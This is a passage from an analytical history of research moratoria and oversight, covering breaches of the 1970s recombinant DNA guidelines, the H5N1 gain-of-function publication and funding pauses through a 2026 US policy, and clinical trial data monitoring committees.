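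The judge relied partly on expert evidence from Gilbert, who had lost the race, but there was other evidence. Ullrich agreed that one of the matches between the two sets of clones was very unlikely to be chance. Rutter and Goodman had also sent each other identical registered letters in March 1977 saying they would keep the DNA. They told the court they had destroyed it, but the judge did not believe them. Goodman's notes of a call that month to Genentech, a young biotechnology company, read in part: "Lay low. Not approved. Can't apply for patent yet."

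The judge declared the patent unenforceable, which would have been a severe penalty, imposed 18 years after the breach. But in July 1997, soon after Cook-Deegan finished his paper, the Federal Circuit, the appeals court for patent cases, reversed that decision. It accepted that the researchers appeared to have used pBR322, but held that breaking NIH guidelines did not affect whether an invention deserved a patent. The university still lost the claims it had asserted against Lilly, because the patent described the rat gene but claimed the human one. The breach itself brought the university bad publicity and an uncomfortable day in the Senate.

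Cook-Deegan classes the UCSF violation as inadvertent, which is fair for January 1977 but not for what the laboratory did after 4 February. The NIH's role is also troubling. Congress was then considering laws to regulate the research, and Cook-Deegan thinks that news of the breach that spring might have wrecked Fredrickson's efforts to keep the rules flexible. If Rutter's account of the telephone call is accurate, a senior official of the agency that enforced the guidelines helped keep a violation off the record when publicity would have hurt the agency too. Walters acknowledges theoretical advantages in separating the funding of research from its oversight, and this case shows a practical advantage.

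### Missing papers at Harvard

Charles Thomas of Harvard Medical School had sat on the committee that wrote the guidelines, and he openly called the dangers "imaginary". Soon after the UCSF story broke, the Environmental Defense Fund, a campaign group, requested the NIH's records under the Freedom of Information Act and found that the agency held no memorandum of agreement for Thomas's recombinant DNA experiments. The press reported this, and Thomas's case also became the subject of a Senate hearing.

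The NIH put Thomas's grants for recombinant DNA work on hold for five months while it and Harvard investigated. They concluded that his laboratory had never broken the safety rules. His staff all said that he complained about the guidelines but followed them. Many of his documents were on file, and one agreement had simply not been forwarded. However, Thomas had misled Harvard's biosafety committee into believing that the NIH was withholding his grants until the committee approved his laboratory for more hazardous work, apparently to hurry the committee along. He admitted that he "misspoke".

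A scientist who had kept to the safety rules lost five months of funding, while a laboratory that had broken them lost none. The suspension was a precaution and the NIH lifted it once the facts were clear, but the contrast suggests how the system worked in practice. An outsider could easily prove that a form was missing. It was much harder to establish what had happened inside a laboratory, particularly when the people who knew had agreed not to write it down.

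### Martin Cline's patients

The second real violation involved human patients. Martin Cline, head of haematology at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), wanted to treat inherited blood disorders by putting working genes into patients' bone marrow cells. In May 1979 he submitted a plan to the university's human-subjects review board. At first, the board and the local biosafety committee each left the matter to the other. Cline and his collaborators then changed the plan to cut the DNA into fragments before using it, which meant it would no longer count as recombinant and the biosafety committee would have no say. The board let Cline reject any outside experts who competed with him directly, then consulted four, all of whom thought the experiment premature.

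Cline did not wait for the board's answer. In July 1980 he treated a 21-year-old woman in Israel and a 16-year-old girl in Italy, both of whom had thalassaemia, a disease in which the body makes too little haemoglobin. The day after he finished, the UCLA board rejected the proposal. He had also used recombinant DNA after all, having told both patients and the Israeli hospital that he would not. Neither patient could have expected much benefit. In mice, a far more aggressive version of the procedure had produced only a little of the desired protein for a short time. (Both women later did well on other treatments and lived for more than a decade afterwards.)

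Rumours of Cline's experiments spread among haematologists over the summer. French Anderson, an NIH scientist with his own interest in gene therapy, heard them and told John Fletcher, the ethicist at the NIH's hospital. Fletcher tracked Cline down by telephone at a hotel in Montreal, and Cline denied having done the experiments. In September the head of the NIH's office for human research wrote to UCLA's chancellor to ask about them, and in October the *Los Angeles Times* put the story on its front page.

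American rules applied even though the patients were abroad. The guidelines covered any use of DNA molecules made with federal money, and the regulations on human subjects covered investigators from any institution that had signed the government's standard agreement. Fredrickson appointed a committee of NIH staff to investigate, and in 1981 he imposed the penalties it recommended. The NIH ended several of Cline's grants early. For three years he had to attach the committee's report to any proposal for NIH money, recombinant DNA work or research on people. Cline also resigned as head of his department.

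These were by far the heaviest penalties in the three cases, but they are weak evidence of how seriously the NIH took the DNA guidelines. Cline had experimented on two patients without telling them the truth, and Cook-Deegan thinks he would have seemed much less culpable if he had broken only the recombinant DNA rules.

In all three cases the information came from outside the system of checks, through a reporter, a campaign group and gossip among rival scientists. This makes it hard to know how many violations were never reported. It also means that a researcher tempted to cheat had more to fear from colleagues than from inspectors, at least in a field where scientists watched their competitors closely.

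### Companies, Congress and Cambridge

Companies could have ignored the guidelines, but they mostly observed them. By 1980 firms such as Genentech and Eli Lilly were voluntarily sending proposals to the advisory committee, which also wrote safety standards for large-scale production. Sending proposals was inconvenient for the companies because the committee normally met in public and, as Fredrickson admitted, the NIH had limited ability to protect trade secrets.

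The circumstances suggest several motives for complying, though Walters does not say what the companies' motives were. A company that hoped to sell a drug would need approval from the Food and Drug Administration. When the health department revised the guidelines at the end of 1978, its secretary, Joseph Califano, directed that agency and others to use their existing powers to extend the rules to private research. Companies also wanted results from university laboratories that were bound by the guidelines, and Goodman's note to himself after speaking to Genentech suggests that a gene in an uncertified plasmid was a problem even for a private buyer. Companies could also expect a law if voluntary compliance failed.

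That threat was serious for a while. Members of Congress introduced 12 bills to regulate recombinant DNA research in 1977 and 1978, and an interagency committee that Fredrickson had helped bring about advised that only a statute could extend the guidelines to everyone. In February 1977 the NIH invited leading scientists to read passages from the proposed laws, including heavy penalties. According to Cook-Deegan, Fredrickson's attitude was that scientists who disliked the advisory committee would like Congress's plans even less. Scientists then lobbied hard against the bills. They were growing more confident that the work was safe, and they could point to the first cloned genes as evidence of its value. Congress was as divided as the public, according to the National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981*, and passed none of the bills.

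The city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, home to Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, halted recombinant DNA research until citizens were satisfied that it was safe. A committee of residents investigated, and the council lifted the moratorium in early 1977. This is a rare case of a legally binding halt that had a stated condition for ending and ended when people outside the field were satisfied. Several other local governments also adopted moratoria. A city could bind a laboratory regardless of who funded its work, which the NIH could not, and Fredrickson feared that scientists would soon face different rules in every town. He later called this one of the most serious threats of the period.

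The bills and local bans probably made scientists more willing to accept the guidelines, since the alternatives looked worse. But they also gave scientists and officials a reason to keep quiet about violations and made the guidelines harder to correct.

### Loosening the rules

The guidelines needed correcting almost at once. Fredrickson wrote that the molecular biologists who drafted them should have consulted more experts on infection, who would have known how unlikely the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli* was to start an epidemic. He also blamed the NIH for issuing rules with no procedure for changing them. The advisory committee began a revision in January 1977 and finished a draft that year, but two rounds of hearings and a review by the health department's lawyers delayed the new version until January 1979. Meanwhile, researchers worked under rules that many thought were out of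 date. Environmentalists sued to stop the research, and the government had to defend guidelines that its own scientists were trying to relax.

The 1979 version of the rules exempted many experiments, reduced containment for others and added more members of the public to the advisory committee. In 1980 the NIH let many researchers who used the standard strain notify only their local committee instead of sending the NIH details of their experiments. About 80% of all recombinant DNA studies used that strain, according to the Congressional Research Service (1982). The NIH lowered physical containment requirements in November 1980. In July 1981 the advisory committee voted to exempt work with the strain, after local biosafety committees wrote to request changes.

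Some of the organisers of Asilomar wanted to go further by abolishing the committee and making the remaining rules voluntary. Fredrickson kept the committee to give advice and reassure the public, and it later took on the review of gene therapy. In July 1996 the NIH proposed to terminate the committee (NIH, *Recombinant DNA Research*, November 1996), but after opposition it kept a smaller version. Walters estimates that Asilomar and the guidelines together set the research back by two or three years at most. That is much longer than the original seven-month moratorium, and most of the delay came from the rules that replaced the halt.

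### When the government stopped paying

The NIH's control over recombinant DNA research depended on continuing to fund it. The government instead sought to control research on embryos and fetuses by refusing to pay for it.

After the 1974 moratorium on fetal research and the lapse of the ethics board in 1980, Congress imposed a new moratorium in 1985 while a congressional bioethics committee studied the question. The committee lost its funding in 1989 without having reported, but the moratorium stayed until Congress lifted it in 1993. The next year an NIH panel recommended rules for funding embryo research. Within hours of the NIH receiving them, President Clinton rejected one that would have let federal money pay for creating embryos for research. Congress then used the annual spending bills to bar funding for any research that destroyed embryos, so the dispute came back every year. In the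 23 years before Cook-Deegan wrote, researchers could seek federal money for such work in only two short periods.

Scientists with federal grants obeyed. Cook-Deegan knew of one possible exception, but nobody had publicly established whether it was a violation. The private clinics that continued in vitro fertilisation were funded by patients' fees and donations, so they had no federal grants to lose. Federal regulations on human subjects didn't cover them either, because those applied only to institutions that took federal research money. In 1988 Congress's Office of Technology Assessment concluded that the moratorium had removed the government's "most direct line of authority" over embryo research and infertility treatment.

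Lawmakers knew that private work would continue, so if they only wanted to keep taxpayers' money out of it, the ban succeeded. But refusing to fund research was a much weaker way to control it than funding it with conditions, because molecular biologists kept their grants by following the NIH's rules, while fertility clinics got nothing for following federal standards.

Grant conditions also work only while the funder is hard to replace. In 1976 few companies did recombinant DNA research. Between 1986 and 1995, according to figures Walters cites, federal spending on health research roughly doubled to $13.4 billion, while industry's tripled to $18.6 billion. By then, the same conditions would have covered a much smaller share of the research. The same limit applied in 2014, when the US government paused funding for some gain-of-function research.

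### How Cook-Deegan's lessons hold up

The most general lesson Cook-Deegan drew for the commission on human cloning was that research moratoria "work well in general but may be violated by isolated individuals". The evidence supports the first half, although violations were hard to detect. The second half fits Cline but not UCSF, where a second researcher, Peter Seeburg, cloned the gene for rat growth hormone in the same uncertified plasmid. Ullrich testified that several people had probably agreed to keep working with the insulin DNA, and the head of the department and an NIH official both knew about the breach. Competition put pressure on the whole laboratory, and a rule designed to catch one person acting alone would have missed most of what went wrong there.

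Cook-Deegan also argued that scientists will respect a constraint only up to a point, and that they would have broken the recombinant DNA rules more often if the rules had been more burdensome, less flexible or scientifically suspect. This is plausible, but these cases are a poor test of it. From 1977 to 1979 the guidelines were inflexible and many researchers thought them scientifically suspect, yet the only known laboratory breach came at the start of that period. Either scientists tolerated poor rules better than he expected, perhaps because they knew a revision was coming, or other violations stayed hidden.

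His warning about overlapping reviews has stronger support. Cline's plan to cut up the DNA would have put the experiment outside the biosafety committee's authority, but the plan was arguably more dangerous and less likely to help the patients. At UCSF, Ullrich similarly had to repeat the work with a plasmid that Cook-Deegan describes as technically inferior to, and less safe than, the one the NIH had yet to certify. In both cases the rules depended on a technical category, and complying meant using a worse technique.

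Cook-Deegan favoured public review at the national level, partly because a local board may find it hard to stand up to a star on its own staff. UCSF's biosafety committee is a fair example of that weakness. UCLA's board is a less convincing example because, although it was slow and gave Cline too much say over the experts, it did refuse him. He had already treated the patients by then, and a national board would have had the same difficulty with a doctor who didn't wait for its decision.

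Cook-Deegan thought Cline's punishment was "swift and fair", because Cline had probably acted to enhance his reputation and suffered mainly in his reputation. A penalty to reputation depends on exposure, and the UCSF group was exposed after the press conference, when it already had the credit for cloning the gene. Cook-Deegan recognised that the rules had distorted the competition between laboratories. The trial judge thought it impossible to know whether UCSF would have reached the patent office first if it had followed the rules that bound its competitors. The appeals court dismissed this as speculation, which left laboratories that had waited for certification with no remedy against one that had not.

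## Journals and funders: gain-of-function research since 2011

The recombinant DNA rules applied to experiments that scientists still wanted to do. In late 2011, the US government had to deal with two experiments that it had funded and researchers had already finished. The researchers had submitted their papers to *Science* and *Nature*, so publication was the only step left to stop.

Both papers were about H5N1, a bird flu virus that had killed more than half of the few people known to have caught it. Most had probably caught it from birds, since the virus did not spread easily between people, but health officials feared it might evolve to do so. Ron Fouchier's group at Erasmus Medical Center in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's at the University of Wisconsin–Madison separately set out to learn whether it could. Each group altered the virus until it passed through the air between ferrets,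 which scientists often use to study how influenza spreads among people.

The results were a useful warning, because nobody had known whether H5N1 could adapt in this way. They were also alarming, because an altered virus might escape from a laboratory and the papers might help someone else make one. Fouchier added to the alarm when he presented his work at a conference that September. *Principals, Agents, and the Intersection between Scientists and Policy-Makers* quotes him calling the experiment "stupid" and the result "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make".

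Scientists disagreed about how deadly H5N1 was. By January 2012 laboratories had confirmed 577 human cases, 340 of them fatal, according to *Engaging the normative question in the H5N1 avian influenza mutation experiments*. The virologist Peter Palese argued that these figures made the virus look deadlier than it was, because doctors were counting only people ill enough to go to hospital. Michael Osterholm and a colleague replied that blood surveys of exposed people supported a death rate of 30% to 80%. Even a far lower rate would have been frightening in a virus that spread like seasonal flu.

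### Three separate halts

A government advisory committee advised the journals to publish the main findings without the details. The researchers themselves declared a pause on experiments, and the government paused funding almost three years later. Accounts often conflate these events. *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* describes the committee as recommending against publication, then mentions a moratorium on research without identifying who declared it.

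| | Publication advice | Researchers' pause | Funding pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who declared it | A US advisory board, December 2011 | 39 influenza researchers, January 2012 | The White House, October 2014 |
| What it covered | Details in two papers | Experiments likely to make H5N1 spread more easily among mammals | Federal money for work likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful to mammals or more transmissible among them |
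| Planned length | None stated | 60 days | About 12 months |
| Actual length | Just over three months | One year | Three years and two months at the health department |
| What ended it | The board's new votes | A second letter from the researchers | A new system of review |

### Advice to leave out the details

The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) advises the US government on legitimate research that could be misused. It had 25 voting seats, for members ranging from molecular biologists to law enforcement experts, and 15 federal agencies had non-voting seats. *Reconsidering the need for gain-of-function research on enhanced potential pandemic pathogens* reports that the editors of the two journals requested the review, while Epstein (2025) writes in *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* that government officials did. The board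 had no legal power over the authors or the journals.

Members of the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) discussed at length which details of the H5N1 studies were safe to publish. "In the end, everybody agreed" to omit whatever would let a reader repeat the work, the chairman, Paul Keim, told CIDRAP, the University of Minnesota's infectious disease news service (*US government urges journals to omit details of two H5N1 studies*). The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) accepted the advice and passed it to the authors and editors on 20 December. The government called the recommendations "non-binding" in NIH's *Press Statement on the NSABB Review of H5N1 Research* (2011).

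Both journals held the papers back, and a month later they were planning to print shortened versions (Grady, 2012, *Scientists to Pause Research on Deadly Strain of Bird Flu*). Non-binding advice was probably enough because so few people had to agree. The 1974 moratorium had needed every laboratory in the field to cooperate, but two research groups and two journals could keep these details out of print, and all of them were already under close public scrutiny.

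However, the advice depended on a promise that flu researchers and health officials would still get the details, which the board wanted to keep only from people who might misuse them. The government announced that it was working on secure access for those with a legitimate need, but the science writer Carl Zimmer summed up its position on how this would work as "We haven't decided yet" (Zimmer, in *Should the New Flu Stay Secret or Does Secrecy Kill*). Vincent Racaniello, a virologist at Columbia University, told Zimmer that a paper without its methods made no sense, since the purpose of publishing was to let others duplicate the findings. He also thought the board had no scientific basis for assuming that a virus that spread among ferrets would behave the same way in people.

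On 30 December 2011, the World Health Organization (WHO) warned that the H5N1 research could undermine an international agreement on pandemic influenza reached earlier that year, in a statement included in the Center for Vaccine Ethics and Policy's *H5N1 transmissable research key documents at 1 Jan 2012* (2012). Under the agreement, countries share samples of flu viruses and expect to share the benefits. The two teams had obtained their viruses from Indonesia and Vietnam, where H5N1 was infecting people. If American officials decided who could read the results, such countries might reasonably ask why they should send more samples.

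### Why the board reversed its advice

The WHO brought researchers and officials together in Geneva on 16 and 17 February 2012. The authors presented unpublished data and corrected some impressions of their work. Fouchier, for example, explained that ferrets previously exposed to seasonal flu did not become severely ill from the altered virus, MDedge reported. Participants favored publishing both papers in full after a delay over publishing parts of them immediately. Anthony Fauci, who ran the NIH's institute for infectious diseases, then asked the NSABB to meet again.

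The board met in closed session on 29 and 30 March. Its members read revised manuscripts, questioned the authors and received a classified briefing. They voted unanimously to recommend publishing Kawaoka's paper in full, and 12 to 6 to recommend publishing the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's paper after further scientific clarifications.

NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) describes the disagreement over Fouchier's paper. The majority thought the altered viruses did not appear to be both highly lethal and able to spread through the air between ferrets, and that the paper would not enable anyone to do harm in the near term. The minority concluded that the viruses spread through the air and seemed as dangerous as the original strain. Minority members were less worried about Kawaoka's paper because his group had worked with less virulent strains.

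The two sides also disagreed about the benefits. The majority had seen new field data suggesting that knowing the mutations could help health officials recognise dangerous viruses in birds and other animals. The minority doubted that H5N1 would evolve in nature as it had in the laboratory. They warned that searching for these mutations might distract officials from more important ones, and that existing surveillance could not detect a highly transmissible virus in time.

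Another reason for the reversal was that the government had still not found a workable way to share the details with selected people. The board wrote that many of the obstacles were legal. One complication was that the Dutch government insisted Fouchier needed an export licence before he could send his revised paper to *Science*, and it did not grant one until late April. In December the board had recommended a compromise between full publication and secrecy. By March it had to choose one or the other, and the majority feared that secrecy would damage the international cooperation on which flu surveillance depends.

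The lack of secure access can't be the whole explanation, because members treated the two papers differently. The six dissenters supported full publication of Kawaoka's paper, so they were evidently responding to what each paper contained. The other 12 members' motives are harder to tell. They had better evidence than in December and also fewer options, and they cited both reasons in their findings without ranking them. They still thought both papers raised concerns about misuse, and they advised against adding anything to Fouchier's that would enable someone to build a virus both highly lethal and transmissible through the air.

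The board depended heavily on the scientists whose work it was judging. Fouchier gave the most alarming description of his virus and later provided much of the reassurance about it. The members also heard from outside influenza and security experts, and scientists often describe new results more carefully after colleagues have questioned them. But when an advisory panel learns the key facts from the developer, it will struggle to tell whether the developer is correcting an earlier claim or defending the work.

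Both papers appeared in full later that year.

### The researchers' own pause

The NSABB's advice concerned what to print, so it did not stop further experiments. On 20 January 2012, while the journals were still holding the papers, 39 influenza researchers announced that they would stop some of the work for 60 days. Their letter appeared in both journals, with Fouchier as lead signatory. The pause went further than the board's recommendation, but Keim, the board's chairman, had promoted it along with Fouchier and Kawaoka, according to CIDRAP's *Researchers announce pause in controversial H5N1 studies*.

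The pause was narrow, covering only research with highly pathogenic H5N1 that would produce viruses more transmissible in mammals, and experiments with live viruses that had already spread between ferrets. As in 1974, those asking for restraint included the researchers with the most work to give up, but they used the same letter to defend their studies as safe and important. Fouchier, García-Sastre and Kawaoka (2012), in *The Pause on Avian H5N1 Influenza Virus Transmission Research Should Be Ended*, said the pause was meant to provide time to explain the benefits of the work and the precautions already in place. The 1974 committee had wanted better evidence or better containment before work went ahead, whereas the flu researchers mostly wanted the public to understand a judgement they had already made. They also hoped that governments would use the time to find solutions.

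The 60-day pause lasted a year because the WHO meeting in February changed the condition for ending it. Participants recommended that the pause continue until the relevant authorities had settled the safety and security conditions for further work. They called that task urgent, and the researchers agreed to wait. The end of the pause now depended on several governments, which worked at different speeds and reached different conclusions. Canada's public health agency had already decided in January that such viruses belonged in laboratories with the highest level of containment. A Dutch advisory commission concluded in March that the enhanced version of the second-highest level, which Fouchier already used, was still adequate. The United States was still reviewing the question in October.

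By then Fouchier and his two co-authors were arguing that it was unreasonable to wait for every country. They thought scientists with permission from their own governments should start again, but accepted that scientists elsewhere should not. On 23 January 2013, 40 researchers, the original 39 and one more, declared the pause over in *Transmission Studies Resume for Avian Flu*. They acknowledged that the work carried risks but concluded that its benefits were greater, because a transmissible H5N1 virus might emerge in nature anyway.

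The US government had still not finished its rules. A day after the announcement, the NIH's Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee backed stronger safeguards for the work (CIDRAP, *NIH panel supports stronger safeguards for H5N1 research*). HHS issued its framework for funding decisions on 21 February. By the researchers' own principle, colleagues who relied on US funding should have waited at least until then.

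Epstein's history mentions no breach of the pause. This is weak evidence that every laboratory complied, because nobody was responsible for checking. However, few laboratories did this work, and most of their leaders had probably signed on to it.

Critics objected more to the researchers judging their own work than to their conduct during the pause. The same small group had announced the halt, defined it, ended it and ruled that the benefits exceeded the risks. The retired judge Susan Ehrlich regretted that there was still no consensus on how to oversee such research (Ehrlich (2014), in *H5N1*). That summer the Cambridge Working Group, a group of scientists, evidently found the flu researchers' assessment inadequate. It urged a curb on creating potential pandemic pathogens until there had been a "quantitative, objective and credible assessment" of the risks and benefits, and a comparison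 with safer methods.

A rival group, Scientists for Science, answered that such work was essential and could be done safely. Its members, who included Fouchier and Kawaoka, also argued that risks and benefits are difficult to assess accurately because research often produces unexpected results. This is true of most basic research, but it weakens the case for ending the pause in January 2013, because if nobody could weigh the risks and benefits accurately, the researchers could not have known that the benefits were greater. In their defence, they had waited for safety reviews by several governments and were not relying only on their own opinion. But those reviews mainly addressed how to do the experiments safely, and the critics also questioned whether the experiments were worth doing.

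### The funding pause of 2014–17

The HHS framework of 2013 gave that second question to officials above the NIH. HHS had to review any proposal likely to produce an H5N1 virus that spread through the air between mammals, and the NIH could not fund a proposal that HHS rejected. Proposals had to meet seven criteria. The first, which Epstein considers the most important and calls the "No Blue Sky" principle, was that the virus could arise through natural evolution. Otherwise scientists might create a danger that would never have existed without their research. In August 2013 HHS extended the framework to H7N9, another bird flu virus.

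A series of accidents in 2014 then undermined confidence in government laboratories. Staff shipped live anthrax bacteria they should have killed, found forgotten vials of smallpox virus, and contaminated a mild strain of flu with H5N1. None of these accidents involved enhancing a pathogen, but they showed that some of the best-equipped laboratories in the country made basic mistakes. Officials had to consider what could happen if a laboratory made such a mistake with an enhanced virus.

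On 17 October 2014 the White House stopped new funding for projects reasonably expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful to mammals, or more transmissible among them by the respiratory route. (SARS and MERS are severe respiratory diseases caused by coronaviruses.) The pause applied to every federal agency, and the government encouraged researchers with other funding to stop voluntarily. For current projects, it required researchers under contract to stop but asked grant holders to pause, according to questions and answers published by the U.S. government (2014) that November. The distinction may have meant little in practice. GBH's *Scientists Fight For Superbug Research As U.S. Pauses Funding* (2014) reports that some scientists described the letters they received as "cease-and-desist" orders.

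The NIH at first identified 18 projects that might fall under the pause and sent letters to at least 14 institutions. The Congressional Research Service's *A Federal Pause in Potentially Risky Influenza Research* compares those 18 projects with the 1,008 grants that one NIH institute issued in fiscal year 2013. When the pause ended, Francis Collins, then the NIH's director, said that it had stopped 21 projects and that the agency had made exceptions for 10 of them, five on influenza and five on MERS.

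An agency head could exempt a project from the pause only by finding in writing that the work was "urgently necessary" for public health or national security. Nearly half the projects passed this seemingly demanding test, so either officials applied it generously or the pause covered a good deal of work that few people wanted to stop. The MERS projects suggest the second explanation. MERS was then a new and often fatal disease, and the pause covered efforts to develop a small animal model for studying it, though most people associated the rule with flu experiments.

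Officials expected the process of ending the pause to take 12 months. They planned two public symposia, a risk assessment and a report from the NSABB, each meant to inform the next. A contractor delivered the risk assessment in April 2016, and the NSABB made its recommendations in May. The White House issued guidance to agencies in January 2017, and HHS adopted its own version in December, which ended the pause for HHS but not for other agencies. According to Epstein, those other agencies never adopted their own review processes, so they still could not fund such work.

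The delay resulted from how the White House had designed the pause. It would last until the government adopted a new policy, with no set date for funding to resume if officials missed their target. A fixed end date would have put pressure on officials, but it might also have let the research resume without new safeguards. The Congressional Research Service warned that a moratorium could drive researchers out of the field or move the work to countries with weaker oversight. It also said the pause's actual impact was unclear.

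The pause also left the NIH to decide which of its own projects were covered. It decided that a grant supporting work on bat coronaviruses at the Wuhan Institute of Virology was not, but it required the researchers to stop and report back if an altered virus grew more than ten times as well as the original. After the Covid-19 pandemic began in Wuhan, Rand Paul and Fauci had a shouting match in the Senate over that decision. Paul insisted that the NIH had funded gain-of-function research at the institute, which Fauci denied. Epstein traces the argument to two meanings of the phrase. Paul meant any work that made a virus more harmful, while Fauci meant work that required special review. The NIH maintains that the viruses in the project were too different from the one that causes Covid-19 to have produced it. Epstein thinks the agency was entitled to make that decision, but a funder that rules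 on its own grants will have trouble convincing anyone who already distrusts it.

### Four proposals in seven years

The 2017 framework applied to research expected to produce an enhanced pathogen likely to be both highly transmissible and highly virulent in people. It no longer relied on a list of viruses, so the organism scientists started with did not matter. Work on vaccines and surveillance was exempt.

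HHS reviewed only four proposals under the framework. In 2018 it approved two projects left over from the funding pause, after changes meant to reduce their risks and increase their benefits. It received a third proposal in 2019 and funded only the parts that did not involve enhanced pathogens. It refused the fourth, submitted in 2024. Collins's figures imply that 11 projects had remained frozen, so nine never reached HHS review. Their researchers may have dropped or redesigned them, or the work may have fallen outside the new definition.

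According to Epstein, the small number surprised people who had helped write the policy. It is also hard to reconcile with a survey of biosafety professionals, in which 63 of the 361 who answered the question said their institutions did research that might create enhanced potential pandemic pathogens. Some of the 63 probably worked at the same places, but Epstein still infers that dozens of institutions were involved. Either many respondents misunderstood the official definition or most of the relevant research was escaping review, and he finds neither explanation reassuring.

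The survey doesn't show which explanation is right, but both point to a weakness in the framework. A project is reviewed only if somebody first recognises it as dangerous, and that is usually the scientist who wants to do the work or the agency that wants to fund it. Researchers complained that they could not "reasonably anticipate" the properties of a virus they had not yet made. Epstein replies, correctly, that a rule meant to prevent dangerous experiments cannot wait for their results, but relying on predictions leaves a lot of room for optimism.

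### From review to a ban

In December 2022 Congress gave the White House science office authority to issue a binding policy for all federally funded gain-of-function research. The policy, published in May 2024, was to take effect a year later. It covered pathogens likely to cause moderate as well as severe disease, and it removed the exemptions for vaccine and surveillance research, as the NSABB had recommended. It also dropped the No Blue Sky principle, a change the board had not requested. Epstein worried that scientists could now justify making a virus that would never arise naturally by arguing that the knowledge might be valuable one day.

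President Trump abandoned that approach the day before the policy was due to take effect. An executive order of 5 May 2025 suspended federal funding for research that might count as "dangerous gain-of-function" and called for a new policy. The suspension stopped 40 projects, about half of them on tuberculosis, according to a Chinese report, 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026). Tuberculosis spreads slowly and is treatable, so it is unlikely to cause the kind of sudden pandemic people feared in 2011. The order also stopped some antibody research with no direct connection to a pathogen.

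The replacement came 14 months later, on 20 July 2026. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bans federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research, which earlier policies had allowed after review. The ban covers work with any biological agent if the work seeks, achieves or has a "substantial risk" of achieving one of seven outcomes and could also have serious consequences for society. The outcomes include making an agent more harmful or transmissible, helping it to resist treatment or escape immunity, and recreating an extinct agent. The policy also covers mirror organisms, which are hypothetical microbes built from mirror images of the molecules found in natural life.

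Research that "could potentially" lead to one of these outcomes is a separate category, which agencies may fund after a single independent body has reviewed it and found that it is not the banned kind. The distinction therefore depends on how likely an outcome is, which researchers and officials had already struggled to predict under the earlier rules. That prediction now matters more because it can determine whether a project is eligible for funding.

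Marc Lipsitch, a Stanford epidemiologist who has long wanted stricter oversight, thinks the policy could prove either too loose or too strict, 虎嗅网 reported. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University believes its purpose is to discourage all research on infectious disease. The policy's text alone can't establish that motive, since it also promises to protect the development of medical products. But a cautious university might well avoid work near such an uncertain boundary. The American Society for Microbiology objected that shutting down such broad categories of research would make it harder to respond to outbreaks (CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*).

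The new review body is more independent than its predecessors. Its members must declare that they have no conflicts of interest, and it may audit up to a quarter of researchers' declarations that their work is not covered. Such checks were not routine under the early recombinant DNA rules. Violators can lose their current grants and access to federal life-science funding for up to five years. The body makes a "final recommendation" to the funding agency, but the policy does not specify whether the agency may fund a project after an unfavourable one, whereas under the 2013 framework a refusal by the department was final.

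In practice the suspension of 2025 was still in force in late November 2026. It will end only when agencies have issued detailed guidance and the review body is in place, according to NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), and flagged projects will then go through the new process instead of simply resuming. The agencies had 120 days to issue the guidance, which meant by 17 November. A week after that date, a list of regulatory changes for researchers, Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, still advised them to watch for guidance and described the flagged projects as paused. By then the halt had lasted about 18 months. (The NIH was also consulting on a replacement for the recombinant DNA guidelines themselves.)

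Private funding remains the largest gap. Every US policy since 2012 has applied only to research with a federal connection, and according to the 2026 policy, stopping the rest would require legislation. The 2026 policy does reach some privately funded work indirectly, because institutions that receive federal life-science funding must report such research even when somebody else pays for it. The government only "strongly" encourages institutions with no federal funding to adopt equivalent oversight, and warns that failing to do so may count against them if they apply for federal money later. A company that never intends to apply would have little reason to heed that warning, although it would still be subject to the separate federal rules on handling the most dangerous pathogens.

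## Stopping powers agreed in advance: clinical trials and a geoengineering test

After 2011 the US government took years to settle who should review dangerous virus experiments and what would justify refusing them. Companies that test drugs on people usually settle both questions before the first patient enrols. They appoint outside experts to monitor the results, and agree with them on when the experts will meet and what might lead them to recommend a halt. In December 2006 Pfizer dropped a heart drug on the recommendation of one such group, days after an executive had told investors that the company was preparing to seek approval for it.

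Researchers at Harvard University similarly promised not to fly a test balloon in Sweden for a climate experiment unless an advisory committee approved. In 2021 the committee recommended a suspension. The flight would have released nothing into the air, but the committee was concerned that nobody had properly consulted the Swedish public, including the Indigenous Saami people.

### How a monitoring committee works

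A data monitoring committee, also called a data and safety monitoring board, is a group of independent experts who review a trial's results while it is still running. The sponsor, usually the company that makes the drug, appoints them. They weigh the benefits against the risks and advise the sponsor to continue, change or end the trial, according to Morgan Lewis' *FDA Releases Guidance on Data Monitoring Committees for Clinical Trial Management* (2024), a law firm's summary of draft guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The guidance was still a draft in July 2026, when Advarra's *The Data Monitoring Committee Charter Is Now a Strategic Governance Document* (2026) urged sponsors to prepare for it.

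The committee's power comes mostly from what it is allowed to see. In a blinded trial, patients and their doctors don't know who is getting the drug and who is getting the comparison treatment, and the sponsor's staff aren't supposed to know either, but the committee can find out. Drexel, Lewis and colleagues explain in *The age of randomized clinical trials* that members usually receive the results for two groups labelled A and B, and commonly ask which is which. A sponsor that stays blind cannot tilt the trial in its drug's favour, but it also gives up the chance to notice problems first.

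A charter sets out the committee's procedures, including its plans for interim analyses and its guidelines for stopping. The Clinical Trials Transformation Initiative (CTTI) recommends that the sponsor and the committee agree on the charter before any patient enrols. This timing matters because nobody yet knows whether a strict rule will help or hurt the drug. Once more patients have died in one group than in the other, any proposed change to the rules looks like an attempt to do one or the other.

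A data monitoring committee cannot end a trial itself. Its recommendation goes to the sponsor, or to a steering committee to which the sponsor has delegated some decisions, and either can formally decline it. The committee is advisory, like the panels that urged biologists to wait in 1974, but a sponsor would face serious consequences for refusing its advice.

### Why five looks are worse than one

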